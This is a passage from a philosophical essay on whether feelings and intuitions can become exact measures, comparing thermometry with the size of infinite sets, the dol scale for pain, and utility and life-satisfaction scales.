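Philosophers study thermometry because it succeeded. Its history can show how people turned a feeling into an exact measure, but not how often such attempts succeed. That history would be the same even if a thousand similar attempts had failed for every one that worked. Using it to predict whether attempts with other concepts will succeed would be survivorship bias, that is, judging a method only by its successes.

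Other concepts have proved harder to measure. In The HPS Podcast, Chang says that psychiatrists invited him to speak about epistemic iteration because their diagnostic categories kept changing with each edition of their manual, and they worried that they were not making progress. Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt argue that concepts such as poverty and social exclusion have too many aspects for a single scale to capture, so measuring them requires several indicators, or different measures for different purposes.

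The objection does not weaken the evidence about temperature itself, because Pouillet's instruments agreed regardless of how many other projects failed. It does affect how much similar agreement should count in favour of a new concept. Suppose independent methods agree for 90 per cent of proposed measures that pick out a single real quantity, and for 20 per cent of those that do not. If half of all proposed measures pick out a real quantity, a measure on which independent methods agree has about an 82 per cent chance of being one of them. If only one in twenty does, the chance is about 19 per cent. These percentages are invented, but the history of thermometry does not supply better ones.

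The checks may also be biased because they come from a success. Thermometry does include failures, and checking whether independent methods agreed would have exposed both Gmelin's frozen mercury and Wedgwood's conversion. But in both cases other instruments could measure the quantity, so these failures do not show how the checks would perform on a feeling that does not correspond to a single quantity.

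## Two other attempts: the size of infinite sets and the intensity of pain

When mathematicians tried to define the size of infinite collections, two strong intuitions contradicted each other, so any exact concept had to overrule at least one. Pain is difficult because people want to measure the feeling itself, whereas the warmth they feel is a sign of something outside them.

### Matching, and wholes and parts

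If every guest at a dinner has a chair and no chair is empty, we know without counting that there are as many chairs as guests. This is an example of the matching principle, which is that two collections are the same size if someone can pair off their members with none left over. The part–whole principle, which is that a whole collection is larger than any part of it, is just as obvious. For example, taking some chairs away leaves fewer.

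For finite collections the two principles never conflict. For infinite ones they do. Pair each whole number with its double:

| Whole numbers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | … |

Nothing is left over in either row, so by the matching principle there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. But the even numbers are only part of the whole numbers, so by the part–whole principle there are fewer of them.

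*Measuring the Size of Infinite Collections of Natural Numbers* (Mancosu, 2009) traces a thousand years of responses to this puzzle. In the ninth century, Thabit ibn Qurra held that the even numbers are half of all numbers, because one of every two consecutive numbers is even. Galileo considered square numbers instead and concluded in 1638 that "equal", "greater" and "less" do not apply to infinite quantities. In the nineteenth century, Bernard Bolzano saw that an infinite set can be paired one-to-one with a part of itself, but denied that this made the two equal in size.

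The German mathematician Georg Cantor kept the matching principle and gave up the part–whole principle for infinite sets. In his theory, two sets have the same cardinal number if there is some way of pairing them off completely. Other ways may fail. If you pair each even number with itself, all the odd numbers are left over, but if you pair each whole number with its double, nothing is left over. This conflict never arises with finite sets, and Cantor had to decide that one complete pairing is enough, however many other attempts fail.

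Cantor proved that infinite sets can differ in size, which kept his theory from being dull. If someone claims to have paired every whole number with a decimal between 0 and 1, leaving no decimal out, we can write a new decimal using only 4s and 5s. We choose its first digit to differ from the first digit of the first decimal, its second digit to differ from the second digit of the second, and so on. The new decimal differs from every one on the list, so no such list can be complete, and there are more real numbers than whole numbers.

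The whole numbers can be paired one-to-one with the algebraic numbers, which are the solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients, such as √2. They can't be paired this way with the real numbers, so nearly all real numbers must be non-algebraic, like π. Mathematicians had regarded such numbers as curiosities.

Cantor saw some truth in the intuition that there are more whole numbers than even numbers. In a passage Mancosu quotes, he wrote that the set of whole numbers has "more reality" than the set of even numbers, though both have the same cardinal number. In the terms used for felt warmth and temperature, Cantor separated the intuition from the exact concept instead of using the concept to correct it.

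### A theory that keeps the part–whole principle

Cantor never tried to measure this extra "reality". In 1995 the Italian mathematician Vieri Benci proposed a way to do it, which he developed with Mauro Di Nasso and Marco Forti into the theory of numerosities. The idea is to count how many members of a set there are up to 0, up to 1, up to 2 and so on, and compare the running totals:

| Count up to | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
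|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Even numbers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Odd numbers | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

From 1 onwards, the running total of whole numbers is always larger than that of even numbers, so the whole numbers have the larger numerosity. The even and odd numbers are harder to compare, because their totals agree at 1, 3 and 5 but differ at 0, 2 and 4. To settle such cases, the theory uses an ultrafilter, which sorts sets of positions into decisive and indecisive ones. Exactly one of the two sets here, the even positions or the odd positions, is decisive. If it is the even positions, there is exactly one more even number than there are odd numbers, and if it is the odd positions, there are equally many.

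Nothing about the numbers themselves gives a reason to choose one ultrafilter over the other, so numerosities fail a version of Regnault's comparability test. The theory also needs a kind of ultrafilter that cannot be proved to exist from the standard axioms of set theory.

In return, numerosities obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic. Adding two infinite cardinal numbers gives the larger of them, so subtraction is not well defined. In *Numbers and numerosities*, Benci (2025) stresses that the part–whole principle restores subtraction, because if a is no larger than b, exactly one number x satisfies a + x = b. If α is the numerosity of the positive whole numbers, then α − 1 and 1/α are also well-defined numbers.

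The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Numerosities* mentions probability as one application. In a fair lottery with a ticket for every positive whole number, each ticket has the same chance of winning. If that chance is an ordinary number, the chances add up to zero or infinity, never to one. Giving each ticket a chance of 1/α avoids the problem.

### Whether Cantor's choice was inevitable

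The logician Kurt Gödel argued in 1947 that there was hardly any alternative to Cantor's definition. He said the number of things in a collection should not change if we alter their colours or move them about. If two collections match one to one, we could in principle alter each thing in one until it was just like its partner in the other. The collections would then be indistinguishable, so they must have had the same number of things all along.

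Mancosu replies that the theory of numerosities gives a coherent reason to reject Gödel's premise, because rearranging an infinite set can change its running totals. Parker, in *Set Size and the Part-Whole Principle*, agrees that Gödel only appeals to one intuition against another, but he also shows that rejecting the premise has a serious drawback. If we mark a point on the rim of a wheel, then another one radian (about 57 degrees) further round, and so on forever, no two marks coincide. If we then turn the wheel one radian in the same direction, each mark moves to where the next one was, and the first place is left empty. The marks now occupy only some of their original places, so by the part–whole principle there are fewer of them than before.

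Small turns can have even larger effects. Forty-four radians is seven full turns plus about one degree, so turning the wheel by about one degree empties 44 places. Every theory that applies the part–whole principle to these sets has this consequence, whatever ultrafilter it uses.

Benci meets a similar difficulty with the set of lists (a), (a, a), (a, a, a) and so on. Adding one more a to each list should not change how many lists there are, but the new set is only part of the original because (a) is missing. His 2025 system excludes such sets. Other part–whole theories, such as the theory of "magnums" in *Counting Sets with Surnatural Numbers* (2023), which uses a different kind of infinite number, cannot avoid the problem of Parker's wheel if they apply to it.

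Parker thinks that a theory that keeps the part–whole principle must either leave many simple comparisons undecided or decide them arbitrarily, but he does not conclude that the principle is false. Cantor's theory also leaves questions undecided, most famously the continuum hypothesis, which concerns how many real numbers there are. But that question is about which matchings exist, whereas knowing every fact about which matchings exist would not settle whether the even numbers have a greater numerosity than the odd ones.

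The wheel seems to give neutral observers a good reason to prefer Cantor's concept for most purposes, since "how many" shouldn't depend on which way a wheel is facing.

The fruitfulness of Cantor's theory is not a decisive argument for it. In 1984 the philosopher Philip Kitcher defended Cantor's choice as rational partly because it extended the laws of arithmetic to infinite numbers, while Bolzano's choice led to no theory. But Mancosu points out that numerosities extend those laws more fully than cardinal numbers do. Cantor's theory still has the advantage of being useful in the rest of mathematics, as with the algebraic numbers. However, mathematicians had been developing it for about a century before anyone worked out a good rival, so some of that advantage may come from the extra work put into it.

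### The dol scale

In the 1940s James Hardy, Harold Wolff and Helen Goodell, at Cornell University's medical college in New York, tried to measure pain with a lamp. They blackened a patch of skin with India ink so that it would absorb all the heat, and their instrument, the dolorimeter, focused the light on it for three seconds. Pain began at roughly 220 millicalories per second per square centimetre, about nine times as strong as bright sunlight.

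Hardy, Wolff and Goodell (1947), in *Studies on Pain*, turned this into a scale, using themselves as subjects. One of them felt a standard heat, then several slightly different ones, and said whether each hurt more, less or the same. The smallest difference the subject recognised in two trials out of three was a just noticeable difference. They counted 21 such steps between the faintest pain and the strongest the lamp could produce, and defined a unit, the dol, as two steps.

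| Pain in dols | Heat (millicalories per second per cm²) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 220 |
| 2 | 248 |
| 4 | 276 |
| 6 | 310 |
| 8 | 365 |
| 10 | 480 |
| 10½ | 680 |

The last half-dol required a larger increase in heat than the first nine dols together. It also rested on little evidence. Two of the five people who compared 480 with 680 millicalories could not tell them apart. Heat above 500 blistered the skin, and the experimenters moved the tests from the forehead to the forearm because burns there were easier to care for. They suspected that the strongest heat was destroying nerve endings near the surface, so the "ceiling" of 10½ dols may have partly reflected skin damage rather than a limit on pain itself.

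The scale also faced the spacing problem. Counting steps measures the quantity of pain only if every just noticeable difference is an equal increase in pain, as the German physicist Gustav Fechner had assumed for sensations generally. Hardy, Wolff and Goodell (1948), in a second paper called *Studies on Pain*, acknowledged that this assumption fails for loudness and tested it for pain. They gave subjects a pain of eight dols and asked them to judge other pains as fractions of it. The researchers' own judgements, on average, matched the dol scale exactly, and those of 70 medical students were generally within one dol of it. The researchers concluded that one pain could properly be called "twice as strong" as another.

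This was better evidence than most scales of feeling have had, because judging fractions and noticing differences are different tasks. But both tasks used the same lamp, and the three people whose results fitted perfectly had invented the scale. The claim about multiples also requires a zero that means no pain, and the experimenters had put zero at the faintest pain. If that pain is one step above no pain, and each dol is two steps, then a four-dol pain is nine steps and a two-dol pain is five, so the stronger is 1.8 times the weaker, not twice.

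Four of the students at first gave very different answers, sometimes calling a one-dol pain six dols. Hardy and his colleagues blamed anxiety and tested them again until most of their reports became normal. Anxiety may have been the cause, but two of the four had suffered major injuries and long periods of pain, and the same lamp may really have hurt them differently.

### Pain outside the laboratory

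By 1950, more than twenty research teams had published dolorimeter results, mostly from tests of painkillers. According to *The Rise and Fall of the Dolorimeter* (Tousignant, 2011), funding had largely moved by the early 1950s to the kind of clinical trial that the American anaesthetist Henry Beecher favoured. Laboratories other than the inventors' had struggled to get equally steady pain thresholds, and the instrument barely registered the effect of aspirin, which plainly relieves pain.

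Beecher treated soldiers in Italy during the Second World War. In 1946 he reported that about three-quarters of a group of badly wounded men had so little pain that they did not want medicine for it, even though hours had passed since their last morphine. They could still feel pain, since they complained as much as anyone about a clumsy injection. He later found that most civilians with surgical wounds did want relief. He thought this was because a wound meant safety to a soldier, who could now leave the battlefield, but disaster to a civilian. In her lecture *What Is Pain?*, the historian Joanna Bourke mentions the opposite case of people who feel pain in a limb they no longer have.

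In Beecher's trials, patients recovering from operations said how much a drug had relieved their pain, and he averaged the answers of 25 or more patients. A third to a half of patients felt better after an injection with no drug in it, so he needed a comparison group who received only that injection.

In *Discrediting the “Discrediting” of Psychophysics*, Nizami and Barnes (2022) dispute the claim by some later writers that Beecher discredited the dol scale. They argue that he criticised the use of pain thresholds to test drugs, and never showed that the scale of 21 steps was wrong. This seems fair, but his evidence from soldiers does show why the scale was of little use at a bedside. Investigators inferred pain from the heat the dolorimeter applied, and the inference worked only while the subject was calm, attentive and in no danger. Patients also wanted relief from their overall distress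 as well as from the pain. Hardy and his colleagues had themselves warned against confusing the intensity of a pain with this distress, which depends on what the pain means and how long it may last.

In 1965 Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall proposed a mechanism that could explain such cases. In their gate control theory, nerve cells in the spinal cord can let pain signals through to the brain or hold them back, and signals from the brain help control this "gate". The theory encouraged new treatments, although many of its details were doubtful. *Where Does it Hurt?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes the pain researcher P. W. Nathan's remark that "Ideas need to be fruitful, they do not have to be right".

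Most clinicians now measure the intensity of pain by asking the patient to give a number from 0 to 10 or mark a point on a line. *Measuring pain in the twentieth century* distinguishes these simple ratings from tools such as the McGill Pain Questionnaire, which also covers the quality of a pain and its emotional effect.

Recordings of brain activity have revived the hope of an instrument that measures pain. In 2013 Tor Wager and colleagues found a pattern of brain activity that distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth more than 90 per cent of the time, and that weakened when people received a strong painkiller. In 2023 Prasad Shirvalkar and colleagues used electrodes implanted in four people with chronic pain to predict, over several months, when each would report severe pain. Both teams trained their methods on what people said they felt, much as the first users of thermoscopes relied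 on touch to learn what the water's movement meant. Thermoscopes later corrected touch, but whether a brain measure could ever correct a report of pain depends on what pain is.

### Feeling hot and feeling pain

In *Naming and Necessity*, the American philosopher Saul Kripke (1980) contrasts heat with pain. People pick out heat by the sensation it causes, but heat can exist without that sensation. A fire would be hot even if nobody were there to feel it, and a chilli pepper can cause the sensation without being hot. People also pick out pain by how it feels, but Kripke argues that feeling that way is what makes it pain, so whatever feels like pain is pain.

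Kripke used this against philosophers who held that pain is identical to a state of the nervous system, such as the firing of nerve cells called C-fibres, just as heat is identical to the motion of molecules. It seems possible for C-fibres to fire without any pain. It also seems possible for molecules to move without heat, but we make that mistake because we are imagining molecular motion that nobody feels as heat. The same explanation does not work for C-fibres, because firing that nobody feels as pain really would be firing without pain.

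Suppose a scanner's readings have matched thousands of patients' reports of pain, but it detects no pain in a patient who is in agony. A bather can accept that water feels cold without being cold, but whatever feels like pain is pain, so the scanner must be wrong.

This protects the patient's feeling, but sincere people can still misreport what they feel. The philosopher David Rosenthal discusses dental patients who say that drilling hurts although the nerve is dead. Once the dentist explains that they are feeling fear and vibration, they usually stop reporting pain. They may have been in pain until the explanation changed how the drilling felt, or they may have misjudged what they felt. Numerical ratings can go wrong in more ways. Someone who rates today's pain 7 and last week's 5 may have forgotten how bad last week was, and Kripke's argument doesn't show that one person's 7 is as bad as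 another's.

Some philosophers reject Kripke's conclusion about the brain without rejecting his contrast. David Lewis held that "pain" refers to whatever state plays a certain role, typically being caused by injury and making people try to escape it, and that this state could differ between humans and other creatures. But he also thought that having a pain and feeling one are the same thing, so his view does not support telling a patient that a felt pain is unreal.

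*Heat and Pain Identity Statements and the Imaginability Argument* replies differently, arguing that heat and pain are alike if we define both as sensations. Felt warmth is a sensation, but people usually also wanted to know about the thing they were touching. They sometimes want to know the cause of pain too, as when a doctor looks for an injury, but finding no injury does not show that there is no pain.

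### The six checks

The checks that justified trusting thermometers over touch give mixed results here:

| Check | Cardinal numbers | Numerosities | Dol scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with intuition or feeling in clear cases | Yes, for finite sets | Yes, for finite sets | Yes, for brief heat |
| Instruments of one type agree | Yes | No; it depends on the ultrafilter | Roughly, and less well in other laboratories |
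| Independent methods agree | No | No | Partly |
| Appears in laws that predict new things | Yes | A few applications | Hardly |
| Conflicts with intuition or feeling have an explanation | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Suits the purpose | For comparing sets by matching | For some problems in probability | For some laboratory work |

Mathematics has no equivalent of comparing a thermocouple with a column of alcohol, but different definitions can still lead to the same result. In the 1930s, very different definitions of what a machine can compute turned out to pick out the same functions. Definitions of infinite size do not agree like this. The even numbers have the same cardinal number as the whole numbers but a smaller numerosity. Number theorists also use a measure called density, by which the even numbers make up half of the whole numbers, and adding one more number to them does not change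 that. This suggests that "size" covers several properties that coincide only for finite sets.

Explaining away just one of the intuitions about size is also hard, because people learned both the part–whole principle and the matching principle from finite collections. If a follower of Cantor says this is why the part–whole principle seems obvious, the same explanation would discredit the matching principle equally, so it gives no reason to overrule one in favour of the other. Parker's wheel gives a better reason to overrule the part–whole principle, because it shows that the principle also conflicts with the belief that moving things leaves their number unchanged.

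For pain, the demand for an explanation guards against a real abuse. In *Pain Sensitivity*, Bourke (2014) describes how British and American doctors discounted the pain of people they looked down on. Some took a Black patient's silence as proof of dull nerves and a Jewish patient's cries as proof of weak self-control. Women supposedly needed less relief because they were stoical, yet also exaggerated their pain because they were hysterical. These doctors could explain every conflict between their opinion and a patient's behaviour, but their explanations would have fitted any behaviour, so they were no evidence of how much the patient hurt.

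## Measuring how good an outcome or a life is

In the 1940s most economists thought that utility, their number for how much a person wants something, could only rank options. Someone might prefer tea to coffee and coffee to milk, but nobody could observe which of the two preferences was stronger. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern replied in their 1944 book on game theory that heat had once posed the same problem. People could feel that one body was warmer than another but not say how much warmer.

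Nobody at that stage could have guessed that the theory of heat would need two numbers, the quantity of heat and the temperature. Only the quantity of heat can be added directly. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called separating the two "decisive", and thought it "quite unforeseeable" how many similar separations economists would have to make.

They also noted that temperature gained its structure in stages. While people had only the word "warmer", any numbers that kept the order were as good as any others. With gas thermometers, people could choose only the zero and the size of the degree, and thermodynamics then fixed the zero. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted to take utility from the first stage, an ordinal scale, to the second, an interval scale. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto had seen that this was possible if people could tell when two differences in utility were equal. Von Neumann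 and Morgenstern doubted that anyone could observe this reliably, so they used gambles.

### Spacing outcomes with lotteries

Suppose a pianist has injured her hand. The best outcome, a full recovery, scores 100, and the worst, losing the use of the hand, scores 0. A stiff hand would score somewhere in between.

To score the stiff hand, imagine an operation that will either cure the hand or ruin it. She would accept the operation if it were certain to work and refuse it if it were certain to fail. Somewhere between these there is a chance of success at which she doesn't mind whether she has the operation or keeps the stiff hand. If that chance is 70 per cent, the stiff hand scores

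$$0.7 \times 100 + 0.3 \times 0 = 70.$$

Once several outcomes have scores, the scores can be used to predict further choices. Suppose the same method gives 90 to a slight weakness and 40 to constant pain. She should then be indifferent between the stiff hand and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the weakness and a 40 per cent chance of the pain, because the gamble's expected score, 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40, is also 70. If she isn't, something is wrong with the scores. Like Regnault's comparison of thermometers, this test doesn't require knowing the true values.

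Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a consistent scale exists for anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms. In plain words, these are:

- For any two prospects, she prefers one or is indifferent between them, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- If she prefers A to B, she ranks any gamble between A and B below A and above B.
- If she ranks B between A and C, a small enough chance of C in place of A doesn't make the gamble worse than B, and a small enough chance of A in place of C doesn't make it better than B.
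- She cares only about the final chances of each outcome, and not about whether she faces them in one step or two.

Later economists spelled out a further condition, independence, which was implicit in the original notation. It requires that if a person likes two prizes equally, swapping one for the other in a gamble doesn't change how much she likes the gamble.

Many people break this condition. In a version of a problem that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953, they prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Let nothing score 0, $5 million score 100 and $1 million score x. The two preferences then require

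$$x > 0.89x + 10 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.11x < 10.$$

The first puts x above about 91 and the second puts it below, so no score fits both. For these people, different gambles give different readings of the same outcome. A defender of the axioms can say they are choosing irrationally, but then the scale describes how they ought to choose, not how they do.

For someone who does satisfy the axioms, we can choose only the zero and the unit of the scale, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Squaring every score and dividing by 100 preserves the order of the outcomes and the scores of the best and worst, but lowers the stiff hand from 70 to 49. The operation with a 70 per cent chance of success still averages 70, so the new scores wrongly imply that the pianist will choose it over the stiff hand.

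This seems to solve the spacing problem that physicists had with thermometers, but only by requiring that a gamble's score be the average of its prizes' scores, weighted by their chances. Someone who preferred the squared scores could take the square root of each prize's score, average the roots with the same weights, and square the result. The operation would then score 49, and this rule would predict every choice as well as the original. Skow's alternative temperature scale works the same way, giving the same entropy by multiplication where the Kelvin scale uses division.

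### Whether the spacing measures goodness

The pianist might satisfy every axiom and still object to the score of 70. She might think that a stiff hand is only halfway between ruin and recovery, and say that she insists on a 70 per cent chance of recovery because she is cautious when her career is at stake. Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered a similar worry, that people may enjoy or dislike gambling itself, and answered that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". The score of 70 is correct by that definition, but it doesn't follow that 70 measures how good the stiff hand is for her.

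The problem is older than their theory. In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the value of money to a person rises with the logarithm of their wealth, so going from £10,000 to £20,000 is worth as much as going from £20,000 to £40,000. A person who values money like this will be indifferent between having £20,000 for certain and an even chance of £10,000 or £40,000, although the gamble averages £25,000. They would make the same choices between gambles whether each extra pound does them less good as they get richer, or every pound does them the same amount of good and they dislike risk.

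The British philosopher John Broome used the name "Bernoulli's hypothesis" for a claim that would settle this. Under this hypothesis, one prospect is at least as good for a person as another if and only if its expected good for them is at least as great. Broome applies it to what is better for people, not to what they prefer, since they can be mistaken about their own good. If the hypothesis is true and the pianist's choices follow what is better for her, then the stiff hand is 70 per cent of the way from ruin to recovery in how good it is for her, and her caution would have to reflect how bad ruin is.

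Broome defends the hypothesis, though he does not think the axioms prove it. He argues that we have no clear idea of how much better one thing is than another, apart from comparisons of possible gains and losses under uncertainty. The way these gains and losses weigh against each other may be part of what gives amounts of good their meaning.

Skow's objection to Thomson's temperature scale applies here too. Thomson made a ratio of temperatures equal to a ratio of amounts of heat, and the pianist's scale makes a ratio of differences in goodness equal to a ratio of chances, 70 to 30. The chances are in that ratio, but this alone does not show that the differences in goodness are. Broome could reply that, before the scale was defined, there was no fact about the ratio of those differences for it to contradict.

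That reply is weaker because gambles are not the only way to compare amounts of good. Health economists also ask how many years of life a patient would give up to spend the rest in full health, and this often gives a lower score than a gamble for the same condition. The pianist could also say where the stiff hand lies between the two extremes. When such methods put outcomes in the same order but space them differently, they disagree as mercury and alcohol thermometers did. Accepting Bernoulli's hypothesis means treating the gamble as the standard. This may be reasonable, but someone whose direct judgement is "halfway" has a reason to question it.

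Even if the hypothesis is true, it does not make one person's score comparable with another's. A professional pianist and an amateur could both give 0 to a ruined hand and 100 to a full recovery, but the ruined hand would probably be a smaller loss to the amateur. The scale counts both losses as 100 points because it sets the end points separately for each person.

### Asking people how happy they are

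Governments and researchers more often ask people directly how happy they are or how satisfied with their lives, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. In the 2023 *World Happiness Report*, the average answer was 7.8 in Finland and 1.9 in Afghanistan.

To compare averages, researchers normally assume that the steps on the scale are equal and that a given number means the same for everyone. If the steps are unequal, an average can mislead even when everyone answers honestly. Suppose two people in one town both answer 5, and two people in another answer 2 and 7. The first town has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. But if true happiness is the square of each answer, divided by 10, the first two people are both at 2.5 and the others are at 0.4 and 4.9. The four people are still in the same order, but the second town now has the higher average, 2.65 against 2.5.

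The philosopher Michael Plant thinks people probably do space their answers evenly. In *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales* (2024), he argues that people answering a survey want the reader to understand them, but they can't agree with one another on how to use the scale, so they have to guess how others will use it. The economist Thomas Schelling posed a similar problem when he asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station. Plant believes equal steps are the obvious choice for a survey, because people are used to them from measuring height and weight. There are infinitely many uneven scales, and nobody could expect a stranger to guess which one they had in mind.

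He thinks the obvious choice for the ends of the scale is the most and least happiness that people actually experience. If someone used 10 for an average good day, they would have no number left for a better one. If their scale covered every logically possible level of happiness, losing a job might take them only from 5.1 to 5.100002.

By contrast, Wodak (2018), in *What If Well-Being Measurements Are Non-Linear?*, argues that nobody is justified in believing without evidence that the steps are equal. People would be inclined to believe this even if it were false, because the answers are evenly spaced numerals. In the same way, someone might think that 32°F is twice as hot as 16°F. Wodak also points out that people often report what they sense on something closer to a logarithmic scale. The loudest sound a person can bear has about ten million times the pressure of the faintest one they can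 hear, a range that would be awkward to report in equal steps. The range from a slight pain to agony may be just as awkward.

Plant replies that evidence of this kind assumes what Wodak doubts. In a test of loudness, experimenters know the strength of the sound, s, and the listener's report, r. They never observe the experience, e, that comes between them. If

$$e = f(s) \quad \text{and} \quad r = g(e),$$

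then the experiment reveals only the combination g(f(s)). Experimenters who conclude that the experience grows with the logarithm of the sound have assumed that people report their experiences in equal steps. Plant is right that such a result cannot show that reports are uneven. But it fits just as well with an experience that grows evenly and a report that is logarithmic. So it gives no support to equal steps either, and Wodak claims only that we do not know.

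The same uncertainty affects philosophers' thought experiments. Wodak discusses an example by Roger Crisp that compares a society in which everyone has a well-being of 50 with one in which half the people have 10 and half have 90. Utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total well-being, counts the two as equally good, but many readers prefer the equal society. Wodak suggests that when readers see 10, 50 and 90, they may picture lives whose true levels are about 5, 65 and 84. One person from each half of the unequal society would then have about 89 between them, while two people in the equal society would have 130, so a utilitarian would also prefer the equal society. Crisp stipulates that the units are equal, but readers may still imagine them as unequal.

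### How uneven the steps are

Some of Plant's evidence comes from height, which researchers can measure. In a 2008 study, Andrew Oswald asked people to mark how tall they were on a line from "very short" to "very tall", and measured them. The marks rose almost in a straight line with actual height. This shows that people can use such a scale evenly, but applying the result to happiness is like Chang's leapfrogging, in which investigators assume a law holds where they cannot check it.

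When another study asked people about their feelings twice, a week apart, the answers of happy and unhappy people changed by about the same amount. Plant (2020) calculates in *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales* that if each step stood for twice as much happiness as the one below it, the mood of someone at 8 would have to vary about 32 times as much as that of someone at 3 for their answers to change equally. This is good evidence against extremely uneven scales, but not against mildly uneven ones.

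The most direct evidence is recent. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. These people then moved sliders along a line to show how far apart they had taken the numbers to be. The sliders started in random positions, so that nobody could produce equal steps by leaving them alone. To measure how uneven the steps were, Kaiser and Lepinteur used

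$$C = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps}}{\text{largest possible standard deviation of the gaps}}.$$

C is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. They compared the slider result with results from other methods:

| Method | Average C |
|---|---|
| Sliders | 0.17 |
| Asking people the size of each gap | 0.12 |
| Telling some people to use equal steps and comparing their answers with other people's | 0.12 |
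| Comparing ratings of height with actual height | 0.14 |
| Comparing ratings of weight with actual weight | 0.17 and 0.24 |

Every method ruled out perfectly equal steps on average, although about 36 per cent of those who passed the slider task's checks said they had meant the steps to be equal. Kaiser and Lepinteur describe the departures from equal steps as mild, and very few people had a C above 0.5.

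The word "mild" may understate how uneven the steps are. On a scale from 0 to 10, a C of 0.17 could mean that five of the ten steps are about three times as large as the other five. Squaring the answers and dividing by 10, which reversed the order of the two towns, has a C of about 0.19. The random starting positions of the sliders had an average C of only about 0.3. In Plant's favour, people's departures from even steps seem to follow no common pattern, so some should cancel out in a large survey.

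Kaiser and Lepinteur then tested how much this unevenness matters. They reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers, each linking well-being to something such as income or marriage, and looked for uneven scales that would turn a positive link into a negative one or the reverse. They could reverse about 60 per cent of the estimates if they allowed any scale that kept the order, and about 25 per cent with the amount of unevenness they had found in people's answers. They could reverse almost none of the main findings that had been statistically significant.

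The sizes of the effects were much less certain. In data from 1.2 million Americans, unemployed people tended to rate their lives lower, and people with higher incomes tended to rate theirs higher. If the steps on the rating scale are equal, someone on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year to make up for being unemployed. With a C of up to 0.2, the figure could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000.

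Plant expected that few practical conclusions would change if the steps were slightly uneven. This holds up well when we ask whether unemployment makes people less satisfied, which depends mostly on the order of the steps, but less well when we ask how much money would compensate them, which depends on the spacing. A government choosing between two programmes usually needs an answer that depends on spacing.

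### Comparing one person's seven with another's

Regnault could compare two thermometers by putting them in the same bath, but nobody can give two people the same feeling to see whether they choose the same number. Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes for this test.

One is a vignette, a short description of an invented person whose life everyone rates. John, in a European study by Viola Angelini and colleagues, is a 63-year-old widower with heart problems, little spare money and grandchildren who visit regularly. If Danes rate John's life higher than the French do, this may show that Danes give higher numbers to the same level of satisfaction. In European data that Daniel Kahneman and colleagues discussed in 2004, 64 per cent of Danes called themselves very satisfied, compared with 16 per cent of the French. When Angelini's team used the vignette ratings to adjust the answers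 in their own study, Denmark fell from first to third. Plant puts the average adjustment for a country at about 0.2 on a five-point scale, far too small to close the gap between Finland and Afghanistan.

This method works only if everyone agrees about how well John's life is going. About 30 per cent of Germans thought he was satisfied or very satisfied, while 20 per cent thought he was dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. They may have used the numbers differently or disagreed about how much a widower's loneliness matters compared with having grandchildren.

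Another test comes from a study of immigrants to Canada from more than a hundred countries, which found that their life satisfaction came to resemble that of other Canadians. If they still used the scale as they had at home, this suggests that people across the world use it in much the same way. But the ratings would also converge if immigrants learned to use the scale as Canadians do, or began to compare their lives with those of their new neighbours.

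A person may also come to use the scale differently over time. Suppose a man rates his happiness at 8, loses the use of his legs, and two years later answers 8 again. He may be as happy as before, or he may now use 10 for a lower level of happiness. A bather who stops noticing the heat can check the water with a thermometer, but we have no such instrument for checking the man's happiness.

People's memories can help a little in checking whether they have changed how they use the scale. In one set of data, about 6,000 of 75,000 people said that their lives had improved over the past year when their yearly ratings had fallen, or the reverse. Kaiser assumed that all of these conflicts came from changes in how people used the scale, and still found that income went with higher well-being and unemployment with lower. Large effects kept the same direction, as they do when the steps on the scale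 are uneven.

Plant concludes that if two people both say 7, the safest guess is that they are about equally happy. This seems reasonable for two strangers, but it is weaker support for adding up small differences between groups. In one study, women's average rating worldwide is 2.95 and men's is 2.93, but an adjustment based on vignettes lowers the women's average to 2.91. In *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales*, Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) draw on long interviews about how people arrive at their answers, and question whether researchers can take the numbers at face value.

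### Whether psychologists can follow the example of thermometry

Some psychologists admit that their scales only rank things, but they expect to improve them because thermometry began the same way. Laura Bringmann and Markus Eronen took this view in 2016, drawing on Chang's and Sherry's histories of temperature. Thermometer makers earned trust in their degrees gradually, without a decisive test, and perhaps psychologists just need time to do the same.

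A popular textbook on psychological measurement refers worried readers to Sherry's article, but Larroulet Philippi notes in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?* that Sherry gave no explicit reasons for optimism. Sherry left psychologists to be "encouraged or discouraged" by comparing their achievements with Joseph Black's. The comparison is not very encouraging so far. Black could mix hot and cold water and reason about the heat that passed between them, but nobody has found anything that passes in fixed amounts from one person to another as the first becomes less happy and the second happier.

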